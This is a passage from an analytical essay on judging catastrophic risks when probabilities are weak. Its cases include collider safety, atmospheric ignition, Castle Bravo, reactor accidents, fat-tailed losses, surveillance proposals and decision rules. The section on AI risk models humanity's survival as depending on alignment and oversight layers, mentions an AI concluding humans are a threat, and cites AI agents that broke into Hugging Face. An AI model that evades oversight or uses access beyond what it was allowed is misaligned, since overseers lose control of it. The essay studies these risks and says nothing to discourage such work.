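Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000, some people worried that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more strangelets. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. Dar and colleagues (1999) used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10^−9 per year of operation.

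Their argument has about 30 steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound they calculated.

Their bound was also only an upper limit on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that it shows only that a larger risk would have left signs that astronomers do not see, so the real risk could be zero or just under the limit. Dar and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. At 2 × 10^−9 a year, their bound would allow a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Even over the planned ten years, it allowed an expected 120 deaths. A second group of physicists wrote that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark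 after Kent criticised it. Both groups misinterpreted the bounds, though their physics may have been correct.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the original assessors had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering whether survivors can trust their own record of survival. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10^−12 a year. If Thomas is right that survivors can trust that record, the omission is less serious, but the assessors had still left the question unexamined.

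The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it might create black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments for its safety. Several physical theories imply that any black hole would evaporate at once. If one didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and done any damage they could. If a black hole was both stable and uncharged, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

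These arguments back one another up, which makes them much stronger than a chain of 30 steps. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* warns against a reassurance that fails if any one of five claims is false. The case for the LHC's safety, by contrast, fails only if all three arguments do. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, all three would be flawed one time in a billion. But if they all relied on a theory with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being badly wrong, that chance would be 100,000 times larger than the chance of three independent flaws.

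Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of a disaster that kills everyone must then be below 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the safety case has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument. Physicists were more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40. To defend such a figure as the total risk, someone would have to put the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw at around 10^−20 each, and no human argument is reliable enough to justify that.

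### Two numbers that nobody can measure

One objection to the correction is that it replaces one calculated number with two guesses. The table shows how much those guesses affect the corrected risk when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Total if the risk given a flaw is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million |
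| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 900 million |

The totals differ by a factor of about 90,000, which shows a regulator that the formula can't give her a precise estimate of the risk. If her limit is one in a million, the formula also shows her which of the two guesses she would need to narrow.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is the harder of the two to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the LHC. One approach is to ask how likely a sensible person would have thought a disaster was before she read the safety argument, since finding a flaw in it would usually put her back about where she started. If so, an argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed can lower her estimate by a factor of a thousand at most, however small the figure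 it gives. Someone who already thought a collider disaster very unlikely, because physicists had built many colliders and knew of no mechanism, can still end up with a tiny estimate, but someone assessing a technology with no such background can't.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such guesses. Engineers warned about the danger before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Their judgement was rough, but NASA had to decide whether to launch, and waiting for better numbers would itself have been a decision. This is a good reply to anyone who would use the calculated figure alone, because doing so amounts to guessing that the chance of a flaw in the calculation is zero.

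Other critics object that more uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true when the calculated risk is 50 per cent, but when it is 10^−9, almost any other value is higher. Critics also say that the method leads to absurd conclusions, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can rule out that *not* dropping it will do so either, and that without a plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel.

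Their own argument might also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is flawed and that people should take a calculated probability of 10^−9 at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the right figure is 10^−6 still gives an overall probability of about 10^−7.

Very small probabilities can be reliable. Lottery odds are reliable because the organisers designed the mechanism and have run it many times. A new experiment usually has neither advantage.

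### The air and the lithium

Nuclear physicists are known for a safety calculation that proved correct and a prediction that failed. The safety calculation addressed Edward Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski showed that it could not, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), though Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world hours before the first test.

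Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report. A fire in the air would have to spread by fusing nitrogen nuclei. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy the region would lose, chiefly as radiation. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. In a passage of their summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they added that no bomb then under consideration could reach the most worrying temperatures.

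The three physicists gave no numerical probability. As Kent notes, they allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and called for further work. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the report that would yield such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work, suggested to Kent that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. In 1979 physicists at the Livermore laboratory reworked the problem and again found that neither the air nor the sea could burn this way. They calculated that igniting the sea would require about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it contains and a bomb of 20 million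 megatons.

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers misjudged a lithium isotope. They knew that lithium-6, about 40 per cent of the lithium according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains, and the extra tritium fed the reaction.

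The same mistake led designers to underestimate the next test, Castle Romeo. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the yield was 11 megatons, about three times what they had expected. Both forecasts relied on the same assumption, so they were not independent evidence that the model worked.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Department, complicates the usual reading of the test as a warning about experts. The test's scientific staff had asked the designers for a maximum yield as well as a likely one. Eleven days before the explosion, the designers sent an upper limit that they did not expect but thought safety planners should allow for, and they considered 15 megatons possible. The organisers used the maximum yield to plan the protection of people and the likely yield to plan the protection of equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group,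 set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons, and this may have saved lives.

Fallout still reached several inhabited atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the unexpected yield made this worse but didn't cause it, since a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of nearly the same height and width. The winds at the important heights were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, but in the wrong direction. Both historians worked for institutions with a stake in how people judge the test, though the telegram with the upper limit predates the test. If they are right, the planners had allowed for the error in yield that later became famous, but they left too little margin for ordinary errors in forecasting fallout, and the islanders suffered as a result.

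The physicists who studied the air were trying to show that a reaction would not sustain itself, so they could exaggerate every danger and check whether that conclusion still held. An omission would have changed the conclusion only if it outweighed the whole margin this created. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so leaving out a reaction directly made their answer wrong. A regulator should therefore ask whether a risk assessment gives a best estimate of the danger or an intended upper bound, and how large an omission the bound could absorb.

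### Reactors and their record

Accidents at nuclear reactors are common enough to test a calculated frequency against the record. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The analysts listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimated how often the safety systems would fail to stop each one. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump fails to respond once in 100 times, and the backup fails once in 10 times when the pump has failed, this sequence of failures has a frequency of one in a million years. Adding up the sequences for two American plants, they estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000.

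Yudkowsky criticises how the analysts collected the inputs that came from experts. Experts gave a best estimate, then limits they were nearly certain the true value lay between. People who start from a best estimate tend to set such limits too close to it. In 1978 a panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis also found that the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty across the whole study, but it could not tell whether the estimated accident rate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

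Chernobyl followed in 1986, and in 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The table compares these accidents with the central estimate. The years of operation are rounded, the last column assumes accidents are independent, and the count leaves out several partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors.

| What one counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
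|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| American reactors only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

Defenders of the study prefer the last row because Rasmussen's team analysed American reactors, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with a dangerous instability and no strong containment building. On a like-for-like comparison, the study predicted 0.25 accidents and one happened, which is not very surprising. Defenders can also point out that the study identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and the Three Mile Island accident had roughly those causes. The study also predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, as was the case at Three Mile Island.

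The like-for-like argument changes how strongly the record counts against the estimate, but it hardly changes the observed rate. In all three rows, that rate is three to five times the central estimate but within the study's upper bound. An error of that size would often not change a regulator's decision about a safeguard. The study therefore did much better than its critics feared, at least on the frequency of meltdowns. It estimated far lower frequencies for accidents that kill thousands of people, and the record is much too short to test those estimates.

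Fukushima is harder to dismiss than Chernobyl because its reactors were of the same general type as one of the two plants in the study. The American sites did not face the same tsunami hazard, but the study had treated floods and earthquakes as minor contributors to risk, and at Fukushima a single wave knocked out the emergency power for three reactors. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the separate generators would have underestimated the chance of losing them all, because generators in the same basement don't fail independently.

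### When the worst case dominates

A model can also be wrong about how large a disaster might be. In 1998 the investment fund Long-Term Capital Management lost more than $500 million in one day. Its founders called the market conditions a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, a day that bad should come less than once in 10^23 days, and the universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old. Yudkowsky concludes that the bell curve was the wrong model and the event was never that improbable.

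A better model for some kinds of loss has a fat tail, in which extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate the average. In a simple power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

x^(−α) for x of 1 or more,

where the tail exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is one half, a loss above 100 has a 1-in-10 chance and a loss above 10,000 still has a 1-in-100 chance. Now suppose that losses can't exceed some maximum M. The average loss is the area under the curve of these chances up to M:

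1 + ∫₁ᴹ x^(−1/2) dx = 2√M − 1.

If α is one half, the expected loss is 199 with a maximum of 10,000 and 1,999 with a maximum of a million. Raising the assumed maximum a hundredfold therefore raises the expected loss about tenfold, and with no maximum the expected loss is infinite. If α is 2, the expected loss is 2 − 1/M, so the same change in the maximum makes almost no difference. An exponent near one half is plausible, since Aaron Clauset's fit to deaths in wars between states since 1823 gives about 0.53.

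A regulator facing such a tail can't use past disasters to estimate the expected loss, because most of that loss comes from disasters larger than any on record. Her decision about a safeguard therefore depends on the worst case she assumes, and she has no data for choosing one.

The economist Martin Weitzman made this problem famous in 2009 with what he called the dismal theorem. His subject was climate change, but the reasoning is general. Suppose future warming follows a bell curve of unknown width. Estimating the width from limited data turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail, just as it produced Student's t in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts. Weitzman combined that tail with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are.

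Suppose a disaster of size z cuts people's consumption to e^(−z) of its normal level. On the usual formula, an extra dollar is worth e^(ηz) times as much to them as in normal times, where η is a positive number that measures how much they dislike risk. The chance of a disaster of size z falls only as a power of z, while the value of the dollar grows exponentially. The dollar's average value over all disasters is therefore infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything today to secure one extra dollar in the worst futures. If the chances followed a bell curve of known width, they would fall fast enough to keep the average finite.

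Weitzman's point was that a choice most readers would never notice can determine the result of a cost-benefit analysis. He did not think society should spend an infinite amount. An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, or by putting a finite value on the survival of civilization, but the answer then depends on the floor or value she chooses.

William Nordhaus, whose economic models of climate change Weitzman was challenging, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach complete ruin. He found the second condition implausible, because it implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin. Societies don't behave that way towards asteroids, for example. The same reasoning would also give infinite weight to every other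 speculative catastrophe, including strangelets and rogue machines, leaving no way to choose between them. He added that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens. Weitzman answered that the climate responds very slowly to such corrections.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite answer comes from the assumptions and should not guide policy. This does not refute Weitzman's more modest claim, because a finite answer is nearly as unhelpful if raising an arbitrary ceiling increases it tenfold. Nordhaus's point about changing course applies fairly well to a technology that does its damage gradually, but not at all to Bostrom's easily made bomb.

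### Multiplying the layers

People who estimate the danger from AI have no accident record like that of reactors, and some have borrowed the reactor analysts' method of breaking a disaster into steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
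- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have destructive goals.

They treat these as four layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50 per cent, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 per cent. It falls to 0.01 per cent if each is 10 per cent, and rises to 66 per cent if each is 90 per cent.

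The multiplication is correct whether or not the layers are independent, provided that each figure is conditional on the earlier failures, which people easily forget. Suppose each of the four layers, considered alone, fails half the time. All four then fail together 6.25 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but half the time if whatever defeats one defeats them all.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers are connected in this way. If powerful AI becomes widespread, people will probably have to use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseer is aligned. If oversight has a 50 per cent chance of success, and half of that comes from methods that need aligned AI, then its chance falls to 25 per cent when alignment fails, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. If a third of the ways to oversee AI depend on alignment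 and another third on a successful ban, the probability of destruction is 10.4 per cent.

The increases come from Grossi's choice to divide the methods equally, which he admits rests on a controversial principle. Someone who had already considered failed alignment when she assigned oversight 50 per cent would have nothing to correct. But his example shows how easily a person can use an unconditional probability where the formula requires a conditional one.

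Grossi also argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate, however carefully someone chooses the numbers. One is that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Adding a catch-all layer for unknown stories, with a 50 per cent chance of failure, halves the result to 3.1 per cent. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with that same chance of failure, the result is 0.39 per cent. Nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, or whether they would fail together. Grossi's variations range from 0.39 to 10.4 per cent, a factor of 27, without any new evidence about AI.

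The other is that trying to strengthen one layer may weaken another, so nobody knows what the consequences of a choice will be. A table with a yes or no for each layer can't show such effects. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and research loses its funding. If powerful AI arrives anyway, perhaps by improving itself, the people trying to control it will have outdated methods. Grossi thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the development of safer reactors and left old ones running. He adds a more fanciful case in which an AI learns that humanity tried to prevent its existence and concludes that humans are a threat.

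In their published reply to other critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, because it leaves out survival stories they haven't thought of, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete in principle, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it. Their confidence is less well founded than this comparison suggests, because most people have been to many parties and nobody has lived through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. The figure also isn't an upper bound on the risk itself. If Grossi is right about alignment and oversight, the conditional figures could be too optimistic, which would make the true risk higher than the calculated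 one.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is a more detailed attempt. It starts from the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries and explains why they don't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. This doesn't work for a large AI model, because nobody can break it into parts with known failure rates. The model may also fail in ways its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

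The method replaces the list of parts with a list of the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can affect. For each item, assessors trace how it could lead to harm in society and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. They use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is too little history to support a single figure. They also record their evidence and assumptions so that others can see which results would change if an assumption failed. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card that developers or regulators can use alongside their own limits.

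Written assumptions are the most useful part of a risk assessment. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that lithium-7 would contribute little to its yield, and an outside reviewer could have questioned that assumption if it had been on a list. Reviewers of an AI assessment could likewise question, for example, the assumption that agents which behave well alone will behave well together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have disproved it. Wisakanto and colleagues say that interactions between AI systems can create risks that are hard to predict by studying each system separately, and they recommend leaving ample room for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

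An assessor who gives a broad range of probabilities must still judge how much to allow for risks she has missed. Suppose she has traced every route to disaster she can think of and puts the total risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. She also thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that she has missed a route carrying a risk of 1 in 100. That possibility adds 1 in 1,000 to the total, ten times the top of her range, so reporting only the range would leave out most of the risk she believes exists.

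## Deciding when probabilities are weak or missing

A regulator who suspects that her list of dangers is incomplete may still have to decide this year what to ban, fund or permit. She can choose a single probability anyway, use a range of probabilities, plan for the worst case, or look for measures that would help whatever the probability is.

### From the urn to surveillance

Bostrom argues that the case for stronger policing and global governance grows with the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis, so his argument needs an estimate of that probability, which his urn metaphor doesn't provide. He arrives at these two remedies mainly by ruling out others. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would consider it an existential catastrophe. Secrecy and controls on materials fail in his story of the easily made bomb, and deterrence fails against people who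 don't care about being caught. The only remaining option against such a weapon is to intercept every attempt.

Bostrom imagines a system called the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what each wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks it might save money by reducing ordinary crime.

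He also considers jailing people in advance whenever "some set of unreliable indicators" gives a more than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. After several cities had been destroyed, he thinks, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But even that ratio would require extraordinarily accurate indicators. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters worldwide. To catch them all and jail only a hundred innocent people for each, the police could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. If they wrongly flagged 1 in 100, they would jail 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter.

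Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger to appear could leave a government too little time to build a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, whereas the warning might come only hours or days before the attacks. He suggests building it early and keeping it mostly switched off, but admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce that risk. He also concedes that people with a bad ideology could gain permanent control of a world government, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh such dangers.

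His more modest proposals include tracking key biotechnology equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines. A new weapon may require specialised skills for its first few years, when careful screening could keep it from most people who would misuse it. These measures protect only against dangers someone has already thought of. Their burden is also small enough that a rough estimate of the risk can justify them, which is not true of universal surveillance.

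### When the response is the danger

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that this kind of reasoning could help cause a catastrophe. They call the chance that a countermeasure does harm "response risk", and governments' habit of using emergencies to strengthen their own authority the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act's provisions broadly underpin the country's current surveillance network. The threat of sudden nuclear war also led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

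They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research, adds that governments often justify such powers by predicting mass panic, a fear researchers have found to be baseless. The study is suggestive, but a government may also use more emergency powers when its relief effort is already failing.

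Cremer and Kemp call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. They are right that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, but existing programmes monitor people far less closely than freedom tags would. Their strongest point is that the armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states that would run the surveillance are often developing the dangerous technologies themselves. Tags worn by ordinary citizens would not protect against these institutions. Bostrom himself thinks that stronger domestic policing could make conflict between states worse.

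Suppose surveillance would remove a danger with probability p but cause something equally bad, such as a permanent tyranny, with probability q. Even if the surveillance cost nothing, it would be worth having only if p were greater than q. Bostrom doesn't estimate p, and Cremer and Kemp don't estimate q, so neither side can use this test to show that the other is wrong.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to judge such proposals, partly because they think diverse groups make fewer mistakes. An assembly is well placed to decide how much privacy people would give up for a given amount of safety, but its members would still need some estimate of how much safety they were getting. Cremer and Kemp also think researchers dismiss outright bans too quickly. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam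 War and seems to have curtailed further research. The treaty shows that states can give up a line of research, though this one probably had limited military value.

### One safeguard under four rules

The rules for deciding without a reliable probability are easiest to compare using one example. A safeguard costs 1 and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Experts agree only that the probability of the catastrophe is between 0.01 and 10 per cent. A range used in place of a single probability is called an imprecise probability. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 100. The safeguard breaks even if the probability is 0.1 per cent.

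To use expected value, the regulator has to turn the range into one number. The point halfway between the two ends is about 5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 50. If she instead treats each order of magnitude as equally likely, her average is 1.4 per cent and the expected loss is 14. If she picks the middle order of magnitude, 0.32 per cent, the expected loss is 3.2. She should buy the safeguard in all three cases. She should buy it even if she strongly suspects that the lowest figure is correct. If 0.01 and 10 per cent were the only possibilities, a 0.9 per cent chance that the higher one was right would be enough, because

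0.009 × 100 + 0.991 × 0.1 ≈ 1.

The main objection to using expected value in these cases is that the probabilities are made up. Cremer and Kemp complain that people apply expected value where information about probabilities is poorest, and that very large stakes can then outweigh very small probabilities. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger claiming to be a wizard offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet. The man thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

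They suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, are much more supportive of using expected value but set a similar condition. They argue that even an extremely small risk of extinction can carry an unacceptable expected loss, but they would act only on risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". Neither pair says where the threshold lies, although it would determine which dangers a government considers.

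Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) sets out a rule that uses the whole range of probabilities. A person following it finds the lowest expected value each option could have within that range, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The rule can explain the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If the share of red balls in Urn I could be anything from none to all, a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning, whereas a bet on Urn II always has an even chance. In the safeguard example, doing nothing has a worst expected loss of 100, so a regulator following the rule buys the safeguard and would have paid up to 100 for it.

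Her decision then depends entirely on the top of the range. If one expert persuades her to raise it from 10 to 20 per cent, she will pay twice as much, whatever the other experts think. She can also waste money by applying the rule to one danger at a time. Suppose she faces 1,000 independent dangers, any of which would cause the same catastrophe, and each has an upper limit of 0.2 per cent. Each safeguard looks worth buying on its own, and together they cost 1,000. But even if every danger were at its upper limit, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 86.5 per cent. The catastrophe can happen only once, so the expected loss is about 865, less than the safeguards cost.

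Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), propose a rule only for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. Even a small chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough, so they would not weigh costs against benefits for such harms. They would require the people proposing a technology to show that it is safe. In the example, the rule doesn't apply if society could recover from losing the 1,000. If the 1,000 is all that a society has, the regulator should insist on the safeguard at almost any price or forbid the technology.

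The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle often forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of those risks. Taleb and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting their rule to ruin, since most choices don't threaten ruin in either direction. Universal surveillance may be an exception. It might make a tyranny permanent, but without it someone might use an easily made bomb, so the rule seems to prohibit both building the system and leaving it unbuilt. Expected value at least allows a comparison. If the safeguard itself has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, the probability at which it breaks even rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

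Nearly all of these rules favour the safeguard at a price of 1, but they differ in the highest price the regulator should be willing to pay.

| Rule | Most she would pay |
|---|---|
| Expected value, halfway point of the range (5%) | 50 |
| Expected value, equal weight to each order of magnitude (1.4%) | 14 |
| Expected value, middle order of magnitude (0.32%) | 3.2 |
| Worst case over the range | 100 |
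| Precaution, if the loss is ruinous | No fixed limit |

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts run each policy through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. They might add a third option to the example, watching for signs of danger and installing the safeguard only after a warning. Suppose watching costs 0.2 and gives timely warning of nine in ten catastrophes. The table gives the average total cost of each option.

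| Option | Probability 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Install the safeguard now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Watch, and install after a warning | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 10.3 |

Installing the safeguard now never costs more than 1, so a cautious regulator would probably choose it. Watching is cheaper if the probability is below about 0.8 per cent. If only half the warnings come in time, that threshold falls to 0.16 per cent. The regulator may therefore learn more by checking how reliable the warnings are than by asking the experts to narrow their range.

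The result depends on the safeguard's cost. If it costs 20, watching is cheaper than installing it now across the whole range, as long as nine in ten warnings come in time. The case for building surveillance early therefore depends largely on Bostrom's claim that the warning might come too late.

Robust decision making still requires judgements about probability. If the analysts had left out the 10 per cent column as far-fetched, watching would have looked much better, but they would have been treating that column as improbable without giving a figure. They also can't test a policy against an invention that nobody has thought of.

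### Putting protection first

A government can also try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The government must be able to tell the two kinds apart, but it doesn't have to predict dates or estimate a hazard rate. Bostrom would discourage methods of altering the climate that one person could use alone, and would promote disease monitoring, better air filters and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. Having protective technologies even a few years before the dangerous ones could help, since they can make the later ones less dangerous.

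Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years ahead which technologies will prove dangerous. They also ask why slowing some technologies and speeding up others worldwide should be easier than a simple ban. Research on bird flu supports their first doubt. Beckstead and Ord describe experiments that modified the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work helped with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in nature. Opponents replied that it did little for vaccines. They also said it didn't help much with monitoring, because laboratories take too long to collect and sequence natural samples. Both sides wanted protection against flu but disagreed about whether this research provided it.

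Researchers can also create a danger by accident. In 2001 an Australian team modified mousepox, a virus that normally doesn't kill mice, and unintentionally raised its death rate to 60 per cent, even among mice that were immune to the original. Two years later another team raised the rate to 100 per cent, but also found treatments that could protect the mice. A funding body would have had trouble classifying either project in advance. Air filters are much easier to classify because they carry almost no risk of starting an epidemic. A government can subsidise them without settling the harder cases.

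Some safeguards protect against several dangers at once. Disaster researchers, as Cooke explains, separate a hazard, such as an earthquake, from exposure (who is in its way) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). People can often reduce vulnerability without knowing which hazard will strike. A nuclear war, a large asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could each darken the sky and ruin harvests, and the same food reserves would help after any of them. Suppose each has a 0.05 per cent chance of happening, and a safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of needing it is above 0.1 per cent. A safeguard against just one of these disasters would not be worth buying, but one that worked against all three would be, because their combined chance is about 0.15 per cent. It might also help against a similar danger that nobody had listed.

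Slowing the spread of a failure also reduces vulnerability. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work Cooke summarises, held that major accidents are inevitable in systems where one part can affect many others and disturbances spread quickly. His remedies include delays and buffers that give operators time to respond. Keeping OpenAI's agents properly separated would probably have slowed the Hugging Face intrusion, even if nobody had predicted what the agents would find. But every added safety device makes a system more complicated, and managers who feel protected may take more risks.

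### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a timing problem for regulators in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Chlorofluorocarbons fit this pattern. Governments agreed to limit them only in 1987, thirteen years after chemists recognised the threat to the ozone layer, and by then refrigerators and spray cans worldwide contained them.

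Whether to act early depends on how the harm arrives. Suppose that restricting a technology at the start causes a loss of 1 unit and restricting it later causes a loss of 50. If the harm appears early enough for the later restriction to work, waiting has the lower expected loss as long as the probability of harm is below 2 per cent. If the harm comes all at once and causes a loss of 1,000, waiting has the lower expected loss only when that probability is below 0.1 per cent. At the start, a regulator may not know which kind of harm she faces. Ćirković's map of possible technologies would give her some of this knowledge earlier, but only for the technologies on it.

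Collingridge's own answer was to make mistakes easier to correct. He favoured making reversible decisions, keeping alternatives available, and monitoring closely for errors. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh apply similar reasoning to geoengineering in a case study printed with the chapter by Beckstead and Ord. If a country used particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the climate and later stopped because of an unexpected side effect, the warming the particles had suppressed might return suddenly and catastrophically. Even without knowing what the side effect might be, a regulator can estimate in advance how much damage stopping after ten years would cause.

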